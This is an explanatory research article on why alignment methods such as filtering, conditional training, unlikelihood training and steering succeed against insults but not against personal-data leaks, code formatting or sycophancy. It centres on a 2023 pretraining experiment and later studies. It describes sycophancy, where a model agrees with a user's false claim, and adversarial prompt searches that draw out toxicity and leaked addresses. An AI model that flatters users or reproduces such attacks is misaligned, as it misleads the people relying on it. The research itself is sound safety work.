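# Why an alignment technique can work for one unwanted behavior and fail for another

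## Four kinds of unwanted behavior and the places where one can intervene

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, and it comes to imitate all sorts of things in them, including plenty that nobody wants to get back. Alignment, in the narrow sense that matters here, is the work of making such outputs rarer. Developers have many techniques for it, and a technique that does well against one kind of output can do little against another. Four short examples show how different the targets are:

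- A student wants help with an essay, and the model writes: "Only an idiot would hand this in."
- The model continues an old mailing-list post and prints the working email address of a real person.
- A programmer requests a Python script. The script runs correctly, but its spacing is uneven from the first line to the last.
- A user writes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model replies: "You're right."

The insult is objectionable because of one word, and the address because it belongs to someone; an invented address in the same format would be fine. No single character in the script is wrong, and the reply about the subtraction would be fine if the user had written 6. A natural guess is that differences like these determine which technique will work. Stating that guess in a testable form requires a few facts about how the models operate.

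### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "right" is usually a single token. An email address falls apart into several pieces, most of them unremarkable. At each point in a text the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

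probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If a developer forbids the first token, the other two rise to 73% and 27%. Banning a word shifts its probability to the remaining words, which may be milder or may include another insult, so a ban does not make a model polite.

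The logits depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the weights change so as to raise the log-probability of the training documents, which is a sum over their tokens:

log P(document) = Σⱼ log P(token j | all earlier tokens)

Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

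A network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a particular text to the logits, change with the text. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice, first with an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then with a small feed-forward network. A list of a few thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so one can speak of directions in that space. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used a very simple method to find directions for behaviors. They averaged the activations over examples that show a behavior and subtracted the average over examples that do not. Multiplying a new text's activations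 by this difference, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score for the behavior.

### Four structures and how to tell them apart

An insult is a lexical property because a limited set of recognizable words carries most of it. A person's email address is a rare, token-specific property, since it is an exact string that seldom appears. Uneven formatting is a diffuse property, spread over a whole text with no single word that is wrong by itself. Agreement with a mistaken user is a context-dependent property because whether an output has it depends on the prompt. These labels are of little use unless we can check them, which we can mostly do with four questions.

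| Property | Can a detector judge a word or sentence alone? | How often does it occur? | Are the same tokens harmless elsewhere? | Does the verdict change when only the prompt changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults (lexical) | Mostly | In a few percent of web documents | Sometimes | Occasionally |
| One person's email address (rare, token-specific) | Its format, yes; whether it is real, no | The category often, each string seldom | The pieces are; the whole string seldom is | Sometimes, with who is asking |
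| Uneven code formatting (diffuse) | Partly; some rules need the neighboring lines | Often many times in one file | Nearly always | Hardly |
| Agreement with a false claim (context-dependent) | No | As often as users are wrong and the model gives in | Yes | Yes, by definition |

Researchers' detectors differ along these lines. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored insults by running the classifier Detoxify on one sentence of the training text at a time. For personal data they used Scrubadub, which matches patterns such as phone number formats and also runs a program that recognizes names. For code they used pycodestyle, which counts violations of PEP 8, Python's official style guide, line by line, though whether a line violates the guide can depend on the lines above it. Insults are the easiest case for a detector. In *Cross-Domain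 Toxic Spans Detection* (2023), ready-made lists of toxic words beat every trained model tested at marking the toxic part of a text from an unfamiliar source.

Frequency is hard to measure. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) estimated that 2.1% of the documents in one web corpus and 4.3% in another were toxic. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) surveyed ten corpora and found estimates from 1% to 16.5%, depending on the corpus. It also estimated that one corpus, mC4-en, contains about 201 million email addresses. Email addresses are therefore common as a category, but a model leaks them one at a time, and any one address may have occurred only a few times. The number of leaks also depends on how one defines a leak. For this reason, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, separately counted all strings with the format of an address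 or phone number and those that they could find in the training data. The prompt also matters a great deal. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) prompted the open model Pythia-6.9B with the exact words that had preceded each of 483 pieces of personal information in its original document. The model completed 13.6% of the pieces verbatim.

Blocking a token also blocks its harmless uses. In the standard example, given by Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a block on "kill" stops a doctor from discussing how to kill cancer cells.

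Researchers have measured how often context changes whether people judge a comment toxic. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, showed 250 Wikipedia discussion comments to two groups of people, one of which also saw the preceding comment. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were judged toxic only with context and four only without it. For example, "Great argument!" reads as a compliment until one learns that it answers an insult. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, examined a Twitter dataset in which 12% of the labels had changed once people saw the earlier tweets. Of these changes, 81% were from toxic to harmless, often because the swearing was only there for emphasis. When one of the authors reread the changed cases, 55% had really needed context, and the rest were mistakes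 or could have gone either way. Context therefore mattered for about 7% of the tweets, which is close to the Wikipedia figure.

No such survey is necessary for agreement with a false claim. Vennemeyer and colleagues define sycophantic agreement as repeating the user's claim when it is false, and genuine agreement as repeating it when it is true. The wording of the two answers can be identical. They counted only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, since otherwise a wrong "yes" might be due to ignorance.

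### Real behaviors mix the structures

The table oversimplifies by giving each behavior one row. Toxic text doesn't have to contain toxic words. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about minority groups, half of them hostile, and 98.2% of the collection contains no profanity or slur. One statement that detectors missed is that breeding has given a group a talent for sports and show business and little else. But human readers labeled 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked as hate speech. The collection shows that toxicity without toxic words is easy to produce, but not how common it is, because the researchers set out to produce it. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, distinguish two degrees of such toxicity. A writer may assert something offensive in clean language, or may state one thing and imply another. Readers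 can often recognize the first from the sentence alone, but may need the whole conversation to recognize the second.

Whether it is acceptable to share personal data also depends on context. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) give the example of a buyer's home address on an online marketplace. The delivery team needs the address after a purchase, but giving it to someone from the retailer's marketing team would be a leak. Similarly, *Say Something Else* (2026) describes a detail that is fine to tell a close friend but risky to tell a manager. In Ebead and colleagues' simulated conversations, models playing the data's owner gave it to the rightful recipient in most cases, though owners with a skeptical character sometimes kept refusing. In some conversations where a real process required the data, models also gave it to the wrong person. A filter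 that recognizes addresses would not help, because it would also keep the address from the delivery team.

Makhlouf and colleagues distinguish memorization, in which a model reproduces strings from its training data, from inference, in which it works out someone's age or occupation from clues in a conversation. With inference, there may be no string to delete.

Some sycophancy can be recognized without the prompt, much as an insult can. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats direct praise as the explicit form of flattery and quiet acceptance of the user's framing as an implicit one. "You are brilliant" is recognizable as praise on its own, although a word list would misjudge "terribly effective", which is praise, and "perfectly adequate", which hardly is. Only the structure of the particular behavior can therefore be expected to predict whether a technique will work, because names like "toxicity"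 and "sycophancy" are too broad.

### Localized in the text, localized in the weights

Insults take up little space in a text, but usually more than one token. Gehman and colleagues cut 100,000 sentences in half, scored the toxicity of each half and found a slightly negative correlation (r = −0.08), which suggests that the toxicity is usually in only one half. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) traced toxic behavior to individual tokens in the training data and got better results when they also penalized the tokens immediately next to them.

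Several layers of a network can contribute to a single toxic word, so insults need not come from just a few components. Coalson and colleagues took 426 prompts for which Pythia-1B, a small open model, predicted a toxic next word, and converted the activations after each layer into token probabilities. The probability of toxic words began to rise at around layer 10 and then climbed steeply through the later layers.

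A behavior can also be localized in a model's activations but not in its output. No single token in "You're right" makes it sycophantic, yet in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B a single direction separated sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.97. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.) This is still not localization in the weights, because many weights can contribute to one direction.

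### Where developers can intervene, and what each method takes for granted

Developers can intervene earliest in the data, before training starts, by removing documents that a detector flags or cutting out the offending strings. This depends on the detector finding nearly all of the bad examples and on the remaining text not teaching the same behavior.

Developers can also keep the bad text in the training data and change the training objective. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a flagged passage, which assumes that the tokens themselves are the problem. Conditional training tags good and bad text differently during training, then uses the "good" tag when generating. It makes a weaker assumption, that the tags are right often enough for the model to associate them with the property they mark.

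Preference training comes after pretraining. Its best-known simple form, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Nobody has to identify which tokens are at fault, but the unwanted behavior must appear in the pairs, and whoever compares the answers must notice it and object to it. An address from one obscure web page will rarely appear in the pairs, and flattery may go unnoticed or be accepted.

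Weight edits change selected parameters of the finished model. DINM, a method that Surana and colleagues describe, does this with a single example and a few training steps. Such edits depend on finding components that do little besides produce the unwanted behavior.

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations during generation:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, w is a direction for the behavior, and α sets the strength, with negative values suppressing the behavior. The method assumes that one direction represents the behavior, and little else, across many different prompts. This held when Vennemeyer and colleagues shifted agreement and praise separately.

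A developer can also write an instruction into the prompt, but this works only if the model can already recognize the property from a description. For example, "Do not print real addresses" won't help if nothing in the model's computation distinguishes real addresses from invented ones.

The last place to intervene is the output filter, which blocks single tokens as the model generates them or checks the finished text. It can work only if the unwanted property is visible in the output, or in the output together with the prompt, and if there is an acceptable replacement for whatever it blocks. The crudest output filter is a word ban. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero in GPT-2 and drew 25 continuations for each prompt. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 88% to 81% with toxic prompts and from 48% to 43% with harmless ones.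 For sycophancy, the replacement is the problem, because blocking "You're right" doesn't give the user the correct answer, 6.

### The hypothesis

These assumptions lead to predictions for each of the four structures. Word lists and token penalties should do best against insults. Data cleaning should help against addresses, to the extent that the detector finds them. Methods that label whole passages should do best for formatting, and methods that take the prompt into account should do best for agreement with false claims. These predictions are hypotheses and could fail in at least two ways. The methods might rank much the same for every property, or the differences might be explained by something other than structure, such as how often a property occurs or how good its detector is.

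Coalson and colleagues ran a modest first test. They trained versions of Pythia-1B with different defenses and scored the outputs with Detoxify, which mostly picks up explicit toxicity, and with a detector of implicit toxicity trained on the ToxiGen statements. For each prompt they recorded the worst score among 25 continuations. Removing training documents that contained listed words lowered the average explicit score by 22% and the implicit score by 18%. Removing documents that Detoxify flagged lowered them by 36% and 26%, and preference training with DPO lowered them by 25% and 27%. As one would expect, both filters reduced implicit toxicity less than explicit toxicity, while DPO did not.

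This is still weak support for the hypothesis. Detoxify both selected the documents to remove and scored the results for explicit toxicity, which favors that filter. The two detectors also may not share a scale. The word list kept more of its effect on implicit toxicity than the hypothesis predicts, perhaps because the second detector also responds to plain insults. A stronger test would apply the same methods to properties that differ more than explicit and implicit toxicity do, as Korbak and colleagues did with insults, personal data and code formatting.

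## One experiment with five training methods and three unwanted properties

Developers usually train a model to imitate all of its training text, then try to train out the unwanted behavior. Korbak and colleagues wanted to change that order. They scored the training text with a detector before pretraining and used the scores to decide what the model should learn from each sentence. Four of their five methods keep the bad text in the training data. They argued that filtering all of it out weakens a model too much, and that fine-tuning comes too late because large models are slow to forget. They tested every method on all three properties, which few other papers do.

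### Models, data and scores

All the models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and each was trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The training text for toxicity and personal data came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a large public collection, and the training text for code came from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub.

The three detectors give scores in different units. Detoxify estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The score for personal data is the number of items Scrubadub finds per character, and the score for code is the number of PEP 8 violations per character. The researchers graded each finished model by having it generate 4,096 short texts without a prompt and averaging the scores. They call this average the misalignment score, and lower is better. The same detector labeled a model's training data and graded the finished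 model.

The personal-data score is an imperfect measure of leaks of rare, exact strings. Scrubadub also counts web links and the names of places and organizations, and it counts an invented phone number the same as a real one.

### The training objectives

In the formulas below, s is the detector's score for one segment, meaning a sentence of prose or a line of code. Ordinary pretraining maximizes Σ log P(segment | earlier text) without using s.

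Filtering uses this formula but drops every document whose average score is above a threshold. The model trains on the remaining documents more than once to keep the number of training tokens equal. For code, the threshold was about one violation per 420 characters.

Conditional training puts a tag in front of each segment, "good" if the score is low enough and "bad" otherwise, and maximizes

log P(tag 1, segment 1, tag 2, segment 2, …)

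The model still learns to predict bad segments, but it learns them as the sort of thing that follows a "bad" tag. When generating, the researchers start the text with "good" and set the probability of the "bad" tag to zero. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, describes this as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(text | good) ∝ P(text) × P(good | text)

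Text that was common in training stays common unless the detector flags it, and no token is penalized for appearing alongside flagged text.

Unlikelihood training does hand out such penalties. It treats good segments in the ordinary way and adds a second term for bad ones:

Σ (good segments) log P(segment | earlier text) + α Σ (tokens in bad segments) log(1 − P(token | earlier text))

The second term is close to zero when the model gives a token a low probability, and it falls steeply as that probability nears 1. Training therefore lowers the probability, and α sets how strongly. In "Only an idiot would hand this in", the penalty applies to "would" as well as "idiot".

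The last two methods come from reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression imitates every segment but gives the bad ones less weight:

Σ log P(segment | earlier text) × exp(−s/β)

With the settings in the paper's appendix, this method penalizes unwanted text very lightly. For toxicity, β was 1, so a sentence with the maximum Detoxify score still gets a weight of 0.37. For personal data, β was 10, so a sentence with one such item every 20 characters would get a weight of 0.995, if the researchers put the raw scores into the formula as written.

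Advantage-weighted regression adds an estimate, V, of the reward that a segment will get, where the reward is simply −s. Each token then counts for more if its segment turns out better than the estimate:

α Σ log P(token | earlier text) × exp((−s − V)/β) − (1 − α) Σ (V + s)²

The second sum trains the estimate itself, and α here divides the effort between the two jobs.

### Results without a prompt

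After ordinary pretraining the average toxicity score was 0.0141. Conditional training brought it down to 0.0011. An average of 0.0141 is what one would get from about 58 certain insults among the 4,096 texts, and 0.0011 corresponds to four or five. (The real scores are more spread out than that.) Korbak and colleagues plot most of the other results without printing the values, but their description is enough for a ranking:

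| Training method | Toxicity | Personal data | PEP 8 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Lowest score | Lowest score | Second lowest |
| Filtering | Second lowest | Second lowest | Lowest score |
| Unlikelihood training | Large reduction | Slight reduction | Slight reduction |
| Both weighted regressions | Slight reduction | Slight reduction | Slight reduction |

Unlikelihood training, which penalizes tokens, worked well against insults but did little about names, addresses or formatting. This result bears on the structural hypothesis because it is what one would expect if insults depend on particular words and the other properties do not.

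The rest of the table gives the hypothesis less support. Conditional training and filtering were the top two methods for all three properties, and the weighted regressions did poorly on all three. For four of the five methods, then, knowing the structure of the property would have helped a developer little. For formatting, throwing out whole files worked better than labeling individual lines, although the hypothesis predicted that labeling would work best.

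### What the methods cost

A model can avoid insults by becoming bad at writing, so Korbak and colleagues also measured ability. Their main measure compares each model with a much larger one, GPT-3 for prose and Codex for code. They let the larger model generate 4,096 texts and computed the average of

log(P(text) under the larger model / P(text) under the small model)

This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is low when the small model assigns high probability to the larger model's texts. The measure also favors ordinary pretraining, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 that way.

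When methods are compared on two measures, there may be no single best one. The Pareto frontier is the set of methods that no other method matches or beats on both measures. Conditional training was the only method on the frontier for all three properties. The paper contradicts itself about how well conditional training did on code. The main figure's caption calls it strictly optimal for PEP 8, meaning best on both measures, but the text places it only on the frontier and adds that filtering had a lower misalignment score. If filtering did score lower, the text must be right.

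Filtering had the highest KL divergence of any method on personal data and on code. But it was the only method to match ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, which asks for short programs and runs them against tests. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed. Conditional training did no better than filtering or either regression method, and unlikelihood training did worst. The claim that filtering reduces ability on code therefore depends on the measure, and HumanEval is closer to what a programmer cares about.

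For the prose models the researchers used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Conditional training came out slightly ahead of ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood training matched ordinary pretraining in the personal-data experiment but had very low accuracy in the toxicity experiment. GLUE, a set of text classification tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model, gave a similar picture:

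| Training method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Most of the differences in the right-hand column are within the error bars. The poor results of the two regressions in the left-hand column may have little to do with their formulas. Both used batches of 1,024 in the toxicity experiment, while the other methods used batches of 64, so the regressions updated the weights a sixteenth as many times for the same number of tokens.

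The unlikelihood results could reflect differences in the strength of the penalty rather than in the structure of the properties. The method had a large effect and large side effects in the toxicity experiment, but a small effect and no visible side effects in the personal-data experiment. The penalty may have been stronger in the toxicity experiment because a sentence counted as bad once Detoxify gave it a toxicity probability above about 0.0008, a threshold so low that many harmless sentences probably exceeded it. The code experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because there the researchers set α to 0.01 instead of 1. A penalty a hundred times weaker could easily explain a slight effect, though it doesn't explain why the method also had the worst HumanEval results.

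### Prompts chosen to provoke the behavior

Text generated without a prompt is weak evidence of how a model reacts to a hostile user, so Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, to search for prompts that bring out the unwanted property. The search starts with a pool of prompts and gives each one the average score of 512 replies from the model under attack. The program then randomly draws four prompts, favoring those with higher scores, and shows them to InstructGPT as examples for writing 20 more. The researchers ran ten rounds per search and ten searches per model.

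The results of unlikelihood training again depended heavily on the property. It produced by far the most robust model against insults but the least robust against requests for personal data, where it did no better than ordinary pretraining. Its advantage on insults held up when the researchers replaced the search with a fixed set of difficult prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. Conditional training and filtering were robust throughout. After ten rounds, conditional training still had average scores up to ten times lower than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal data. But scores for every method kept rising each round, with no sign of leveling off.

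The worst prompts are more informative than the averages. The ordinary model's outputs had an average toxicity score of 0.96 when the prompt was a string of obscenities. The worst prompt found for conditional training reached 0.16, and the worst for unlikelihood training, the single letter "B", reached 0.008.

With personal data, however, the worst prompt listed for conditional training led to more items per character than the worst one for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's worst prompt was "Twitter:", which led to 0.036 items per character. For conditional training, it was a list of five made-up email addresses, which led to 0.058, or one item every 17 characters. Presumably the model continued the list, and the ordinary model might well have done the same if the search had found such a prompt. Still, the case shows how the tag can fail. The researchers put the "good" tag before the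 prompt, but in training that tag almost never preceded a sentence containing an email address. The model seems to have followed the addresses rather than the tag.

For code, the detector scored the prompt together with the reply, so a badly formatted prompt raised the score by itself. This makes the robustness results for PEP 8 hard to interpret.

### Feedback in fine-tuning only

Most developers apply alignment methods after pretraining, so the researchers also tested that order. They took ordinary models partway through pretraining and switched to one of the five methods for the rest, about 1.66 billion tokens for models switched at 50% and 300 million for those switched at 90%. They left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which was the standard method at the time, because their attempts at it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

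Starting late was worse for every property, and clearly so for toxicity and personal data. On personal data, conditional training from the start reached a score of 0.0013, or one item per 770 characters, while fine-tuning on 1.6 billion tokens reached 0.0018. The paper gives a score of 0.0023 for fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens", but the setup includes no such run. The entire training budget was 3.3 billion tokens, and the score almost certainly belongs to the run on 300 million. In the same passage, the paper also describes pretraining as two to three times as effective as that short run, but 0.0023 is only 1.8 times 0.0013. The thesis repeats this passage and the contradictory caption unchanged.

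The short run was also at a disadvantage because a model that has never seen the tags has to learn them first. Both its alignment and its ability dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the 300-million-token run. But starting late was also a large disadvantage under attack. On personal data, it took ten rounds of hostile prompts for the models trained with tags throughout to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

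### How far the comparison reaches

The experiment tests only one property of each structure, and none that depends on the prompt, as sycophancy does. If unlikelihood training does badly on PEP 8, the reason could be that formatting is diffuse, or it could be something peculiar to Python. The code models were also trained on different data from the others.

The properties were also measured in different units, and a 92% drop in the average probability of toxicity may not be as hard to achieve as a 92% drop in names per character. We can therefore compare how the methods rank on each property, but not the size of their effects across properties. All the models were tiny by current standards. The experiment also doesn't show why the results of unlikelihood training varied so much. Testing that would have required, for example, using the same penalty strength everywhere or comparing two kinds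 of toxicity with different vocabularies.

### Later work with larger models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison across all three properties. Researchers have studied the methods individually, mostly for harmful content, and some of the results carry over.

The advantage of early tags survives later fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, inserting a warning tag at 5% of the token positions in harmful passages. During generation, a search procedure drops the continuations after which the model would be most likely to produce the tag. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless math problems, which often undoes safety training, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The rate was about 8% for the model trained with tags from the start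 of pretraining and about 30% for the model that saw them only in later instruction training. Other differences in the training data may explain some of that gap, since the second model seems to have had ordinary pretraining data, while the first also saw examples of refusals and harmful pages rewritten as educational text.

Filtering did much worse than it had in 2023. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on the safest documents, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a similar setup in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Before any fine-tuning, and with ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe data was the least safe of the four they compared.

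These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the two experiments measured different things. Korbak and colleagues counted insults in text that a model produced unprompted, and a model that has seen few insults produces few. Refusing a harmful request requires recognizing it as harmful, which is harder for a model that has never seen anything similar. This fits the structural hypothesis fairly well, since whether to refuse depends on the prompt. But the experiments differ in so many other ways that the evidence is only suggestive.

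*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) draws a related distinction between filtering out toxic text and filtering out medical text. Earlier studies had found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognizing toxicity in new text, but models trained without medical text could still reliably recognize medical text. The paper's explanation is that a filtered model has still seen the words that occur in toxic text, but in harmless settings, whereas much medical vocabulary is new to it.

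Developers still filter pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist to remove 8.42% of the pretraining documents, aiming to keep dangerous knowledge out of models with 6.9 billion weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual and similar content, and scrubbing sensitive personal details from all the pretraining data. The developers handled the two kinds of content differently, but the report includes no test of whether the difference was necessary.

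Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, extended conditional training from two tags to 844. They derived the tags from features that an interpretability tool had found inside another model, and trained a model with 3 billion weights to write text that has or lacks given features. They also moved the tags from the text to a separate input, so that the text cannot overwrite them. Their reason was that if a model has to infer from context what kind of text it is producing, whoever writes the context controls the inference. The same reasoning applies to the list of email addresses.

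The separate input made the steering much harder to undo. An attacker trained to write counter-prompts removed 2 of 37 steered concepts from this model, but 21 of 47 from a similar-sized model that had learned to follow steering instructions in its prompt. The evaluation covered 100 concepts, enough in principle to compare how easily different kinds of property can be controlled, but the main results are averages over all of them.

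Two studies partly retested token penalties. In one, Coalson and colleagues penalized at most 2% of the training tokens, choosing those their analysis tied most closely to toxic output. In Pythia-1B, this lowered the average worst-case toxicity score by 80%, compared with 36% for filtering with Detoxify. LAMBADA accuracy fell from 50.9% to 46.4% with the penalty and to 49.1% with filtering. Korbak and colleagues had also found that unlikelihood training, which uses a different penalty formula, strongly reduced insults but worsened performance on LAMBADA. The only unwanted property Coalson and colleagues tested was toxicity.

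In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing properties. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B, an open model, on data that included toxic Reddit posts. One version received the unlikelihood penalty on toxic sentences. Another was not trained to predict those sentences but could still use them as context for what followed. They limited the penalty to sentences that their classifier scored above 0.99, because penalizing doubtful sentences too made the model slightly worse. Even so, the penalized model was worse than the other version at predicting harmless Reddit posts, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.91 compared with 17.14. The two versions did not differ on the model's usual training text.

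Their other test used the names of invented people and things. Models trained with this approach could answer questions about these people and things while avoiding their names. A name is an exact string, more like an email address than an insult, so training on selected tokens can evidently suppress such strings under some conditions.

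## Why penalizing tokens suits insults better than addresses or formatting

Unlikelihood training worked well against insults in the 2023 experiment but did little about personal data or badly formatted code. Korbak and colleagues didn't test why, but a likely reason is how the penalty changes the logits.

### One penalized token

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced the penalty, mainly to stop models from repeating themselves. Take a position where the penalized token has probability p and some other token has probability q. A small rise in the penalized token's logit raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and a small rise in the other token's logit lowers p at the rate pq. Training tries to increase log(1 − p), which falls at the rate 1/(1 − p) as p grows. Multiplying these rates gives the gradient, or the direction and strength with which training pushes each logit:

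push on the penalized token = −p

push on another token = +pq / (1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.3 and two other tokens share the rest equally, with 0.35 each. The penalized token gets a push of −0.3 and the others get +0.15 each. If a training step changed the logits by exactly these amounts, the penalized token's probability would drop from 30% to about 21%. If p were 0.001 instead, the push would be only −0.001, and the probability would drop from 0.1% to 0.09985%. The penalty therefore has little effect on a token that the model was already unlikely to produce.

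Ordinary training does the opposite, pushing harder on less likely tokens. When the model learns to imitate a token with probability p, the token's logit gets an upward push of 1 − p, which is 0.7 at a probability of 0.3 and 0.999 at a probability of 0.001. At the lower probability, one appearance in a good sentence therefore cancels out 999 appearances in penalized ones.

### A whole penalized sentence

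The penalty also lowers the probability of the harmless word "would" in "Only an idiot would hand this in", but many good sentences in the training data contain "would" and raise its probability again.

A rough calculation shows where this ends. Suppose that similar contexts occur N times in the training data, and that a given token comes next G times in good sentences and B times in penalized ones. Each good appearance pushes its logit up by 1 − p. Each penalized appearance pushes it down by p, and so does each good sentence in which some other token comes next. If nothing else in these contexts carries a penalty, the pushes balance when

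G(1 − p) = (N − G)p, so p = G/N

Ordinary training would settle at (G + B)/N. The counts in the following table are invented, and each row stands for 1,000 similar contexts.

| Next token (invented example) | In good sentences | In penalized sentences | Probability after ordinary training | Probability after unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slur | 1 | 19 | 2% | 0.1% |
| The digit 7 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 9% |
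| The name "John" | 45 | 5 | 5% | 4.5% |
| A line break | 180 | 20 | 20% | 18% |

The slur loses 95% of its probability and the other tokens lose 10%. The difference comes entirely from how often each token appears in good text.

An email address consists mostly of tokens like the last three, and it is hard to suppress for another reason too. If a model has memorized one address and gives each piece a probability of 0.9 once it has written the piece before, the penalty pushes each piece down hard, by −0.9, and may well stop the model from reciting that address. But the next person's address follows different words and depends on different associations in the weights, so the model can still recite it. A slur is the same token wherever it occurs, so penalizing it in one sentence helps to suppress it in all the others.

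### Damage to ordinary prediction

As with a word ban, the other tokens gain the lost probability in proportion to what they already have, whether or not they are any better. When the penalty lowers the probability of "would" in a flagged sentence, it doesn't indicate which word should have come instead.

The original method was a little safer in this respect because, at each position, it trained the model on the correct token as well as penalizing a set of others. But the penalty can still have odd effects. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) examines the case of a single penalized token that is very probable, which means above one half when the penalty weight is 1. By the paper's own formula, the push on every token that is neither correct nor penalized then changes from negative to positive. If the penalized token has a probability of 0.6, an irrelevant token with a probability of 0.1 gets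 a push of +0.05, where ordinary training would have given it −0.1, so the model learns to write irrelevant words. The paper concludes that training will lower the correct token in this case, but this doesn't seem to follow, since the push on the correct token always stays positive in the formula.

Penalties have similar side effects in reinforcement learning. GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question and compares them, raises the probability of the better answers and lowers that of the worse ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that lowering the probability of wrong answers to math problems could also lower the probability of correct ones, or keep it from rising much. The paper weakened the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers where it most hurt the correct answers, which improved results in models with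 0.5 to 3 billion weights.

A later theoretical analysis, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), finds that the harm is worse when the model gave the wrong answer a low probability, and when that answer resembles the correct one in the model's internal representations. The effect of low probability is the reverse of what happens in unlikelihood training, because lowering log p directly gives a push of −(1 − p), which is close to −1 for a rare token. Resemblance probably matters for both kinds of penalty. A badly spaced line of code has nearly everything in common with a well-spaced one, more than an insult has in common with a polite reply.

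### How well this explains the 2023 results

The account fits the ranking that Korbak and colleagues found, but they did not count how often particular tokens appeared in good and bad sentences. A weaker penalty can't explain why personal data was harder than toxicity, because the penalty had a weight of 1 for both, according to the appendix.

The penalty was a hundred times weaker for code, but that probably doesn't explain the weak result, because the weight makes little difference in the rough calculation above. With a weight of 0.01, the line break would end up at 18.4% instead of 18%, and the slur would still fall to about 0.1%. Most of the drop happens because the model no longer imitates the flagged sentences. The weight would matter more in contexts that occur almost only in bad text, where the model has few good sentences to learn from.

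Such contexts are also the main problem with the account. A transformer processes each digit in context, and it can learn that certain tokens are bad in certain places. The "@" sign must occur far more often in sentences with an email address than in others, so the penalty should suppress it much as it suppresses a slur. Similarly, a letter directly after a comma in Python nearly always breaks the style guide. If the account is right, unlikelihood training should have reduced email addresses more than the names of people and places, which have no such marker. The published score adds all these items together, so it can't show whether that happened.

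Overlap between good and bad text also can't fully explain the side effects. In the personal-data experiment, a sentence counted as bad if it contained even one name or web link, so the penalty must have fallen on many harmless words. Yet only the toxicity model did badly on LAMBADA.

### OpenAI's goblins

In one case from deployed models, the unwanted property was very easy to find because it was the use of particular words. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overly familiar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words in the search. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, in answers unrelated to the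 creatures.

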